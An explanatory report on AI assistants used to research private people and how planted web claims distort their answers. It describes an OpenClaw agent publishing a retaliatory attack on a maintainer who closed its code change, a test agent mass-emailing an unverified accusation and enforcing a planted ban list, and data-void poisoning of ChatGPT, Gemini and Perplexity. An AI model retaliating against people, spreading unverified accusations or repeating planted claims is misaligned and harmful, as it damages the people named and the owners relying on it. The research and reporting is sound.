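# AI assistants as background checkers, and how planted claims about private people affect their answers

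## What happens when someone asks an AI assistant about a person?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a program built on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Early assistants answered from that training alone, but most can now also search the web. A retrieval-augmented assistant searches the web or another collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. People ask these assistants about all kinds of things, including other people, such as when a recruiter asks about an applicant, a landlord about a tenant, or someone going on a first date about their date.

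Almost anyone can publish a web page, and so can a program acting on its own. Some of these pages contain planted reputational content, which is text published to change what other people, or their software, conclude about a named person. Most experiments on planted text concern products or invented concepts, and few concern people. This section first describes the ordinary case, in which nobody has planted anything.

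### From the question to the answer

A recruiter might type an applicant's name and current employer into an assistant and ask whether there is anything she should know. The companies that run assistants publish only outlines of what the assistant does next, but the outlines are consistent with each other.

The assistant first determines whether to search the web. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. A question about an unknown job applicant is an obvious example.

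ChatGPT typically rewrites the recruiter's question into one or more targeted search queries, and it may send narrower ones after the first results come back. It might search for the applicant's name with the employer, then for the name with a city or former job found in the first results. Google describes a similar process for its AI Overviews and AI Mode, called "query fan-out", in which the model generates a set of related queries that run at the same time. ChatGPT may also use what it has stored about the user when it rewrites a query, and it may pass the user's rough location to the search provider. Two recruiters who ask the same question about the same applicant can therefore get different pages.

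The assistant then runs the search. Google's AI features use its ordinary search index and ranking, so a page that Google has not indexed cannot enter the answer this way. OpenAI sometimes uses outside search providers and discloses only that it ranks results by "multiple factors". The least documented part of the process is how commercial assistants choose which results to open and how much of each to read.

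Last, the model receives the text of the chosen pages together with the question and writes a reply, normally with links. OpenAI's tools for developers include citations in the text by default, but OpenAI warns that these can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 searches with short factual questions. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, 91% of the answers were right in February 2026, but more than half of the right answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Those were general-knowledge questions, and the results for questions about private people could be quite different.

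The assistant gives the recruiter a paragraph, after choosing the pages, weighing them against each other, dropping some of their qualifications and putting the rest into one even tone. A traditional results page would have given her ten links, each with a site name and a snippet, and left her to notice that one was a newspaper and another an anonymous forum. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) likens such an answer to a newspaper article, because the AI rewrites other people's words, while a search engine only points to them. A German court took a similar view in 2026 when it treated an AI Overview as Google's own content, according to Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

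### What the model already knows, and about whom

The model also draws on what it learned in training. For a head of state or a film star, the training text included thousands of pages, so a single false page competes with both what the model learned and the other pages a search returns. In the rest of this report, a private individual is a person with little or no press coverage and few web pages about them. Most applicants and tenants fit that description.

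Language models are unreliable sources of facts about people who seldom appear in their training text. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains that a model stores statistical associations between a name, a property and a value, rather than documents about a person. For people who seldom appear, these associations are too imprecise to reconstruct anything individual. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, asked five models about 30 computer scientists with web search switched off, and between 0% and 7% of the facts returned were correct. Computer scientists publish under their own names as part of their work, so they probably appear in training text more often than most private people.

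So the answer about a private individual depends almost entirely on the pages the assistant finds. If there are only four pages and one of them is malicious, what the model learned in training will not counteract it. Such searches are known as data voids, which are queries with so little reliable content that a few new pages can dominate the results.

Turning on search affected whether the models answered, as well as what information they had. Three of the five models refused at least 70% of the requests without search, but none of the standard search modes that Chen and colleagues tested refused any.

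### How much an agent can find

A more patient recruiter might use a deep-research agent, which runs many searches on its own and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the company's deep research product as doing multi-step research that ends in a report. Before launching it, OpenAI worked on strengthening privacy protections around personal information published online, which suggests that the company expected people to use it to research individuals. Building a profile from scattered information used to take too much expertise and time to do on a large scale, but *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) argues that language models have changed that.

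Chen and colleagues have the best measurements. They built an agent called IcebergExplorer and gave it two things about each target, a full name and a main affiliation. The agent works in a loop:

- It writes queries from what it knows so far and scores each search snippet for relevance to the target, for novelty, and for the likelihood that the page behind it holds something valuable.
- It opens the pages that pass, condenses them, and checks that the text really concerns the target.
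- It adds each new fact to a running file, or replaces or deletes an old one, then looks for gaps in the file and searches again.

The targets were 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, all of whom had consented. Human annotators then checked every fact. A fact counted as correct only if it was true and explicitly tied to the target. For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science did the same job by hand, and the researchers also put the task to several ordinary assistants. A selection of the results:

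| Who or what searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students (average of three) | 15.4 | 100% | 18 min | none |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 min | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 min | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 min | 3% |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 min | 0% |
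| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 s | 0% |
| Perplexity with search | 10.5 | 53% | 15 s | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 with search | 6.0 | 3% | 26 s | 0% |

The paper's headline claim of over 90% accuracy in under ten minutes for under $3 combines figures from different models. The $3 figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person. GPT-4o was fast, but it refused requests about nearly a third of the targets. Even so, for a few dollars at most, an agent collected several times as many facts as a trained person did in comparable time. The makers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

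For someone making a hiring decision, the number of errors matters as much as the number of facts found. The students found few facts and got none wrong. The Gemini version found 96 facts per person with 93% accuracy, so six or seven were wrong. The GPT-4.1 version got about twenty wrong per person. In both cases the errors were mixed in with many true facts. Ordinary assistants varied enormously, and nearly everything DeepSeek V3 with search reported was wrong or about somebody else, so the reliability of a recruiter's results depends heavily on which product they use.

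Researchers are unusual in having university pages, publication lists and code repositories. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because such records are easy to verify, and describe the exposure they measured as a probable upper bound. To test whether the result held for other people, they ran a second study in which 30 volunteers of mixed ages and occupations checked their own profiles. IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This suggests the result is not limited to researchers, though volunteers for a privacy audit may not be typical either. The 92% is hard to compare with the 79% that the same model scored on researchers, because the grader changed. Nobody in either study knew everything there was to find, so the figures measure how often the agent was right but not how much it missed.

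The agent inferred some details that appeared on no page. One volunteer had posted restaurant visits and café locations, none of them sensitive. The agent used the pattern to work out the person's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, and the volunteer confirmed all of it. Dishonest posts could presumably lead an assistant to false conclusions in the same way.

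Chen and colleagues did not test that directly. In the loop they describe, no step examines who wrote a page or why, and a newer or more detailed statement can replace an older one, so it seems a planted page could affect the answer. To protect the people being profiled, they added decoy instructions and fabricated data to personal pages, which disrupted the agent in at most 0.23% of trials. But those decoys were aimed at software, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent would pass on an ordinary-looking accusation from a forum.

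### When the facts belong to someone else

An answer can also damage a person without anyone having lied. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, include identity errors in their classification of the mistakes language models make about people. In an identity error, the model confuses people with the same or similar names, and either attaches one person's facts to another or merges the two into a single biography. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls it "entity conflation" when true facts produce a false answer in this way.

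Identity errors are hard to catch because opening the cited source seems to confirm them. Suppose the assistant tells the recruiter that the applicant has a fraud conviction, and cites a court report about someone else with the same name. She opens the report and sees that it is real and the name matches. She could spot the mistake only if the page included an age, a photograph or a home town.

Magnussen and Böhme distinguish this from the role error, in which the model identifies the right person and event but gets the person's role wrong. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described a German court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. His name appeared alongside those crimes on many pages because he had written the articles.

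Nobody knows how common identity errors are. Magnussen and Böhme searched incident databases, legal complaints and the literature, and found very few documented cases of any kind of personal inaccuracy. They suspect that many more cases go unreported, and they list the lack of reliable sources on non-public people among the possible causes. They call for a dedicated benchmark.

The closest measurement comes from searches for research papers, many of which give their methods the same catchy name. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested keyword search over 144,523 paper titles, giving the search engine the same type of clue about each target paper. The search ranked the right paper first 85.1% of the time when the name was unique and 59.4% when other papers shared it. These results may not carry over to people, and an assistant that can send follow-up queries has more to work with than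 a single keyword search. Still, the drop of about 26 points shows that a clue beyond the name does not always make up for the name being shared. In a search for a person, an employer's name is this kind of clue.

Tool builders know that an AI can confuse one person with another. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, presents a program that compiles files on well-known experts from their public work. Its first stage only establishes which person the user means. A later stage compares every quotation with the stored source text, and it rejected 41 of 311 quotations. Kassis notes that passing this check proves only that the words are in the source, which may still belong to a different person.

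Conventional background checks also contain errors of this sort. Rohit Chopra, then director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, described a renter whose screening report listed an eviction in a state where she had never lived. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers such reports, but it is less clear whether it covers a chat assistant's answer about a person.

### How many people do this

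Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. It surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. It did not report how many use chatbots to look up other people.

The main evidence on how often people use AI tools to research someone is Cloaked's *Your Digital First Impression*, a survey of 1,057 US adults. Among users of dating apps, 22% had used an AI tool to research someone before a first date, compared with 6% of everyone else. Among active job seekers, 18% had done so before a professional meeting, compared with 9% of others. Conventional searches were much more common, with 49% of women and 37% of men saying they had googled a date. Cloaked sells privacy services, so it benefits if the subject looks alarming. It does not explain how it recruited its respondents, 44% of whom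 were millennials, or say how many used dating apps. The figures are good evidence that the practice extends beyond a small group of enthusiasts, but they are not reliable enough to establish exactly how common it is.

Resume Genius surveyed US hiring managers in June 2026 and found that 35% use AI for "background checks and verification". That could mean a chat assistant or specialised screening software that queries court records, because the question did not distinguish between them. The company also gives its sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another. *AI Tenant Screening* (2026), from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes dedicated systems that check criminal records, evictions and credit scores for landlords, but nobody seems to have counted how many landlords just ask ChatGPT.

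### The path of a false claim

A planted page in the recruiter's search results can harm the person it describes through several steps. Someone publishes the claim, a search retrieves it, and the assistant repeats it. Exposure means that the planted page turns up in the search and its text reaches the model, while adoption means that the model presents the planted claim as true or probably true. Exposure does not guarantee adoption, since a model may read an accusation and leave it out, or report it as an unsupported allegation from an anonymous account.

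In the fourth step, the recruiter may check the source, ask the applicant about it, or quietly move on to the next candidate. The fifth step is correction, through the site that hosts the page, the search engine, the assistant's maker or a court. This may never happen, because somebody has to notice the error first. In Cloaked's survey, 47% of Americans did not know that they could look themselves up on an AI tool, and in Resume Genius's, a fifth of hiring organisations did not tell candidates that they use AI. An applicant who hears only that someone else got the job has no reason to look for the page.

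## Who plants damaging claims, and can an AI agent do it unprompted?

People with a grudge planted damaging claims about private individuals long before AI agents could publish anything. A small industry hosted the claims, copied them from site to site and charged to remove them. Its methods and prices provide a baseline for judging what AI agents change.

### The trade in accusations

The reporters Aaron Krolik and Kashmir Hill described this industry in *The Slander Industry* (2021), a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. They downloaded more than 150,000 posts about some 47,000 people from a dozen complaint sites, then searched Google and Bing for about 6,000 of those people. The posts appeared on the first page of results for roughly a third of the people they searched for. Bing displayed an accusation about one Ohio woman in bold at the top of the page, as it does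 with facts about presidents. The sites were clunky and full of text, "as if they're intended to be read by machines, not humans".

Most of the writers seem to be people who feel wronged. For *Libel Inc*, Bhalerao and McCoy read at least 50 posts on each of nine such sites and sorted them by purpose. Many posts complained about an unfaithful partner or the person that partner had cheated with. Others exposed someone as a sex worker, warned of an alleged fraudster or predator, or just insulted someone's looks. The sites take submissions through a short anonymous form and check nothing. They usually put the subject's full name in both the title and the web address, where a search for that name can easily match it.

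To test how a post spreads, Krolik wrote an insult about himself and submitted versions of it to five sites, each with a selfie carrying a different hidden watermark. A copy of one appeared on another site within two hours, and within a month there were 21 copies on 15 sites. A recruiter or assistant that found several copies could easily have mistaken them for separate complaints.

Advertisements for removal services beside the posts help explain the copying. The owner of one copying site told the reporters that copied content brought in visitors. He also sold a $699.99 package in which he changed a page's code so that search engines would ignore it. Another removal service charged at least $750 per post and often paid the complaint site an "administrative fee". Registration records, email addresses and advertising accounts linked one web developer to two removal services and to several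 of the complaint sites from which they offered to remove posts. He said he only provided the sites with services. A customer of one of those removal services said he had paid $4,000 to have two posts removed, and that copies began to appear months later.

Complaint sites sometimes sell removal themselves. According to an earlier New York Times report, also carried by the NZ Herald, there were hundreds of complaint sites, and one charged up to $2,000 for "arbitration" of false posts. In a court admission reproduced by Reason's legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, someone who sold removals described paying a hacker $1,000 for each complaint the hacker deleted from a site, and charging clients $1,000 to $5,000.

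Bhalerao and McCoy checked whether paid removal works. They asked six services for the price of deleting one post, and five quoted prices from about $2,000 to $5,800. They also followed 2,312 live posts for four weeks, and two disappeared. The data don't show whether this is because hardly anyone pays or because the services rarely deliver. One service also offered to "spread fake news about a political rival", so customers could pay it to plant claims as well as remove them.

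Each of these accusations required a person angry enough, or paid enough, to write it. In February 2026, an AI agent wrote an accusation against a programmer, possibly without anyone asking it to.

### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review code changes other people propose. Shambaugh described the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, and in three sequels under the same title: *More Things Have Happened*, *Forensics and More Fallout* and *The Operator Came Forward*. Most of what is known about the case comes from these posts, so it relies mainly on the target's own account.

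An AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make part of matplotlib run slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free framework that connects a language model to tools, a memory and online accounts, and lets it work with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands each proposed change, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Writing it up for them had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code from a human either.

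The agent replied with an article of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name. It did so 30 to 40 minutes later, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, a secondary source. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's code contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. In the article, it used the contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, attributed the rejection to prejudice and insecurity, and presented some invented details as fact. It then posted a link to the article in the matplotlib discussion, where other contributors would see it.

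Much of the article was factually accurate. Shambaugh did reject the code because an AI agent had submitted it. The damage came mainly from the motives the article attributed to him, which nobody can verify. A second post by the agent listed lessons from the episode, including "Blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior", which is close to a definition of planted reputational content. The agent later apologised in the discussion and in another post, and continued proposing code changes to other projects.

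Shambaugh thought that a person who found the article would probably ask him about it or click through to the original discussion. He was less sure about AI assistants, and asked whether ChatGPT, when HR at his next job has it review his application, will "find the post, sympathize with a fellow AI", and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. Researchers have tested on other material whether models favour text written by other models.

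Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his situation, but their safety filters often ended the chat at once. He credited the AI companies' self-regulation. Two readers of his blog suggested instead that people had covered the agent's pages with a piece of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue when they read it. A chat that ends early doesn't show whether the assistant would have repeated the accusation, and Shambaugh didn't publish his questions or count the outcomes.

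Repeating the test on him now would not settle it either, because the story went viral and a search for his name should find extensive coverage explaining the article and its origin. An ordinary job applicant would have no such coverage.

### A second false record

On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case. It attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocks AI crawlers, and he guessed that an AI assistant had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead.

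The reporter responsible gave a slightly different account, which Dupré recounts in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He said he was ill with a fever when he tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental AI tool. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and during that exchange he mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site pulled the article the same day, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, when an apology from the editor-in-chief replaced it. The reporter had lost his job by the end of the month.

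The invented quotations were bland and did Shambaugh no obvious harm. Still, within days of the first article, a well-known news site had added a second false record about him without anyone intending to deceive. A recruiter would trust that site far more than an agent's blog. The site corrected the error quickly because Shambaugh noticed it and because the site had an editor, a written policy and readers it wanted to keep, while the agent's blog had no one comparable behind it.

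### How much did the agent do alone?

Shambaugh first wrote that "more than likely" no human was telling the agent to attack him. Two kinds of evidence came out afterwards. One was a log of the account's public activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, which shows the agent active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that period.

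The other was a statement from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, blog often about its work and schedule its own reminders. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", which in context seems to be missing a "not". After the complaints arrived, they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

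The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained none of the usual elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

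These claims differ a good deal in how far an outsider can check them:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software was running the account | 59 hours of activity at regular intervals | Yes, the log is public |
| Software wrote the article | Typical AI style, invented details, two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession | Partly |
| The person who came forward controlled the agent | They could publish on its blog | Partly |
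| The published SOUL.md is genuine | The agent posted a matching version, without the last few lines | Hardly, since the operator could post there too |
| Nobody ordered the attack | The operator's word, and the agent's comments that guidance came later | No |
| Nobody read the article before it went up | The operator's word | No |

A fuller account of what the agent did is unlikely to emerge. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the machine the agent ran on, which left its internal records unrecoverable. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a full record of the agent's actions.

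From the start, some people questioned whether an AI agent had acted on its own. 404 Media wrote, before the log and the operator's statement came out, that there was no way to know whether MJ Rathbun was an agent or a person pretending to be one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that it is trivial to prompt one to do it while staying in full control. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Readers of Shambaugh's blog said that the article did not sound like the agent's other posts, and that an operator annoyed by the rejection had an obvious motive. People do pose as agents, and Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents.

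Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These odds are one man's judgement, but he lists evidence both for and against his view. He notes that the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes while the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests different writers, but also that the operator could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours.

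The log is strong evidence against a human impostor, who would have had to keep up a machine's schedule for two and a half days. It is much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because one short message telling the agent to retaliate would have left the same trace. The apology and the lack of further attacks fit an agent acting alone, but they also fit an operator who had second thoughts. An undirected attack seems the most likely explanation, though the case for it depends on the word of an anonymous operator who has every reason to play down their part.

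Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack, since either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the person under attack, but the answer matters for predicting future attacks. If the operator gave the order, agents are a new tool for people who already bear a grudge. If not, a person could become a target without having a human enemy.

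### Agents under test

Researchers can establish who told an agent what in a laboratory experiment, but not in the matplotlib case. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The results are individual cases, so they show what can happen but not how often.

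In a test run after the two weeks, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash. She told it that an invented man was planning violence and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash did not try to find out whether the man had done anything or whether he existed. It emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Within minutes, recipients were asking the researcher about the email.

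Ash also acted on written accusations. Another researcher planted a list of "banned members" and their alleged offences, such as violence, in a document that Ash treated as its rules. When the researcher asked it to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team.

The agents did refuse other requests. One would not publish a fake system announcement containing disinformation and hidden instructions for other agents. One would not forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Both requests came from people who were not the agent's owner, while the order to spread the accusation appeared to come from the owner. An owner who wanted to smear somebody could give that order without impersonating anyone.

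Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when someone asks through their websites. One of his readers doubted that this offers much protection, because a user could ask for an emotional response to discrimination without mentioning an attack.

None of these agents attacked anyone unprompted. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how little initiative their agents took. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers did not see more initiative after fixing it. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenClaw agents readily start feuds. But MJ Rathbun's operator says they told it to publish often and to answer maintainers without asking. An agent with those instructions needs no further permission to publish an attack, so "unprompted" here means only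 that nobody asked for this particular article.

One episode came closer to spontaneous gossip. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira, unprompted, that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us" and trying to manipulate them. The two agreed to be more careful. Doug was right, since the researcher was testing them, and the authors count the exchange as a good sign. But one agent had passed a negative judgement about a named person to another, and the judgement influenced how both would treat similar requests. An incorrect judgement could presumably spread the same way.

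### What it costs to attack and to answer

Complaint sites had already made it much easier to attack someone than to respond. Krolik needed only a few minutes and a selfie to post his insult. Removal services would have charged about $20,000 to take down the resulting posts, with no guarantee that new ones wouldn't replace them. He used a free form, which few victims seem to know about, to remove 26 links from Google's results, but the images kept coming back. Bhalerao and McCoy advise against replying on the site because the extra activity can attract more abuse and push the post up in search results.

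An agent can do most of the work that was left to the attacker. Someone using a complaint site still had to know the victim or find out enough to write something damaging. Chen and colleagues' profiling agent compiled dozens of mostly accurate facts about a stranger for a few dollars at most. MJ Rathbun did its own research, writing and publishing, and its operator says they contributed replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. The matplotlib case is not an example of this, but the money and effort required seem unlikely to prevent it.

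Answering a damaging claim has not become easier in the same way. Shambaugh spent hours on his first rebuttal and followed it with three more long posts. He was also unusually well prepared. He immediately recognised the author as an AI agent, knew how OpenClaw worked, and had already removed his personal information from data brokers. He also had a blog, and journalists took an interest. A tenant or a job applicant might have none of these advantages.

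Despite those advantages, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, by his own rough impression. This happened mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's article, and less where readers had started from his account or the full discussion. An assistant's answer could likewise depend on which pages it opens, and Shambaugh's blog blocked AI crawlers. He spent part of a day trying to turn the blocking off but could not work out how.

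## Why are searches for a private person's name easy to distort?

If only three web pages mention a job applicant and someone publishes a fourth, almost anyone who looks the applicant up will come across it. Search engines had this weakness long before AI assistants began to rely on them. Researchers first described it in work on extremism and breaking news, so applying it to private people takes some extrapolation.

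### Data voids

Golebiewski and boyd (2018) introduced the term "data void" for searches that turn up little relevant content. In one of their examples, Bing and Google both listed tens of thousands of results for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people, but the first page was mostly weather, property and directory pages that software generates for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the town, so the search engines had few clicks to learn from. Golebiewski and boyd concluded that a newcomer could fairly easily get a page about the town into the top results. Those results matter most because fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to a second page.

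People often exploit a void by publishing pages about a term that few others use, then giving people a reason to search for it, perhaps by mentioning it on talk radio. Breaking news can also prompt searches. In 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, and people turned to search engines for information. Within hours, Twitter and Reddit users had linked the town and the gunman's name to "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution.

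The first report listed three types of data void, and the 2019 edition by Golebiewski and boyd lists five. Neither covers private individuals, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation.

| Type of void | How people exploit it | Closest equivalent for a private person |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | They post false claims before reliable reports exist | Someone suddenly named in connection with a crime |
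| Strategic new terms | They coin a phrase, surround it with content and push it into public debate | An insulting nickname |
| Outdated terms | They publish fresh content under a term that others still search for but no longer write about | A former surname |
| Fragmented concepts | They use separate wording for one subject, so that different searchers find different pages | Two spellings of the same name |
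| Problematic queries | They supply content for loaded searches that reputable sites ignore | The name plus a word like "fraud" |

An ordinary name is closer to Harrold-Oklaunion than to any of the five. Few people search for it, and people-search sites generate pages for names much as directories do for towns. An Assembly Fellowship project (2020) on the life cycles of data voids found that news coverage quickly fills breaking-news voids, while "long tail" voids persist and slowly gather problematic content. A private person's name belongs in the long tail because journalists are unlikely to write about that person.

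An attacker also doesn't have to give anyone a reason to search for the name. A recruiter, for example, already has it from the applicant's CV and plans to look it up.

### Where the theory fits badly

A search for a person's name usually returns genuine pages about other people who share it, and for a common name there may be thousands. These can push a planted page far down the results, so a common name offers some protection. That protection weakens once a recruiter adds an employer or a city to the search, because a planted page that includes the same detail will match better than the namesakes' pages. Namesakes also create a risk of mistaken identity.

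Many people have more online than the theory suggests, but they can still have no reliable pages on the subject an accuser chooses. Chen and colleagues' profiling agent found dozens of facts about ordinary volunteers. A race result or a staff page, however, doesn't show whether someone cheated a landlord.

The older way of attaching a claim to a person was "Google bombing". Google treated the words of a link as a description of the page it led to, so if enough sites linked to a page with the same phrase, it ranked highly for that phrase even if the words appeared nowhere on it. From 2003, searches for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography, and in 2007 Google changed its system to stop most such pranks. A planted page needs no cooperation from other sites and reaches people who search for the person's name, whereas a Google bomb needed a number of sites to cooperate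 and mainly reached people who searched for the insult.

### Three pages or three hundred

Suppose one page about a person is planted, and an assistant opens up to five pages about that person at random. If there are three genuine pages, the assistant opens all four, including the planted one. If there are three hundred, the chance that it opens the planted one is 5 in 301.

| | 3 genuine pages | 300 genuine pages |
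|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant opens the planted page | 100% | 1.7% |
| The same, if the planted page is 20 times as likely to be picked as any other page | 100% | 28% |
| Planted share of the pages opened, when the planted page is among them | 25% | 20% |

Perhaps surprisingly, the last row shows that once the assistant has opened the planted page, that page makes up about the same share of what it reads in both cases. Thin coverage mainly makes the assistant more likely to open it. The second row matters because real search engines don't choose pages at random. An attacker who is good at getting pages ranked can overcome much of the disadvantage of targeting a well-covered person, but doesn't need that skill to target an obscure one.

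Golebiewski and boyd recommend filling voids with good content, because new malicious pages can easily replace any that a search engine removes. In this example, a person with three genuine pages would need six more to bring exposure down to 50% and 46 more to reach 10%, which few tenants could arrange.

### One planted page in each of 56 voids

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the thin-coverage case. They invented 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering all five types of data void, and published one page for each claim. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim three times, in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

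The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of the answers. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google never appeared, and the rate among the rest was 42%. The 100% in the worked example is an upper limit because it assumes that the search engine has indexed the page and that the assistant opens everything it finds. Planted material appeared most often for breaking-news claims and least often for loaded questions. Much of the remaining variation came from differences between individual voids, which the researchers could not explain.

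Neither the choice of assistant nor the tone of the question had a large effect on whether the planted content appeared, but tone did affect how often answers included a warning. Of the answers that used or cited the planted page, 41% included some expression of doubt when the question was sceptical, but only 16% did when it was neutral. A recruiter who asks what there is to know about an applicant is asking a neutral question.

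These claims were about concepts and events because the researchers avoided anything defamatory about real people. They also did not compare voids with well-covered subjects, because differences between the topics would have confounded the result. One of their pages attached an absurd claim to a heavily reported criminal case, and its content appeared in one answer out of nine. That is consistent with the theory, but it is only one page, and content from another page, on a much less reported topic, appeared no more often.

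### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried something similar on himself, which he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. The others were invented people and real reporters who had agreed to be included. Within 24 hours, Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and only Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

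Germain is not a private individual, and a search for his name would find plenty of genuine work. But nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, and Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic. Other pages about the topic were missing, much as they would be for an accusation against someone whose other pages are all about work. Assistants that send several narrow queries may be especially likely to run into this gap, because adding "complaint" or "lawsuit" to a name filters out most of the person's ordinary pages.

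His second hoax was closer to the case of an unknown person. He invented several traffic police officers, gave them names and police departments, and published a list presenting them as gifted hula-hoopers. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for the topic during their conversation, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers and their feats as real.

Both hoaxes show how little it takes to establish a claim about a named person. But because the claims were flattering and silly, they don't show whether an assistant would accept an accusation as easily.

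Google later revised its spam policies to count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as spam, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May and says it applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change to the BBC test, though Google says it clarified rules it already enforced. Most of the practices the policy lists involve volume or technical tricks, such as mass-produced pages, bought links and hidden text. A single readable page accusing a former tenant of something would not obviously count as any of them.

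### Why assistants do better on state propaganda

If one article can fool several assistants, governments that publish millions should have little trouble. In fact they have had only limited success.

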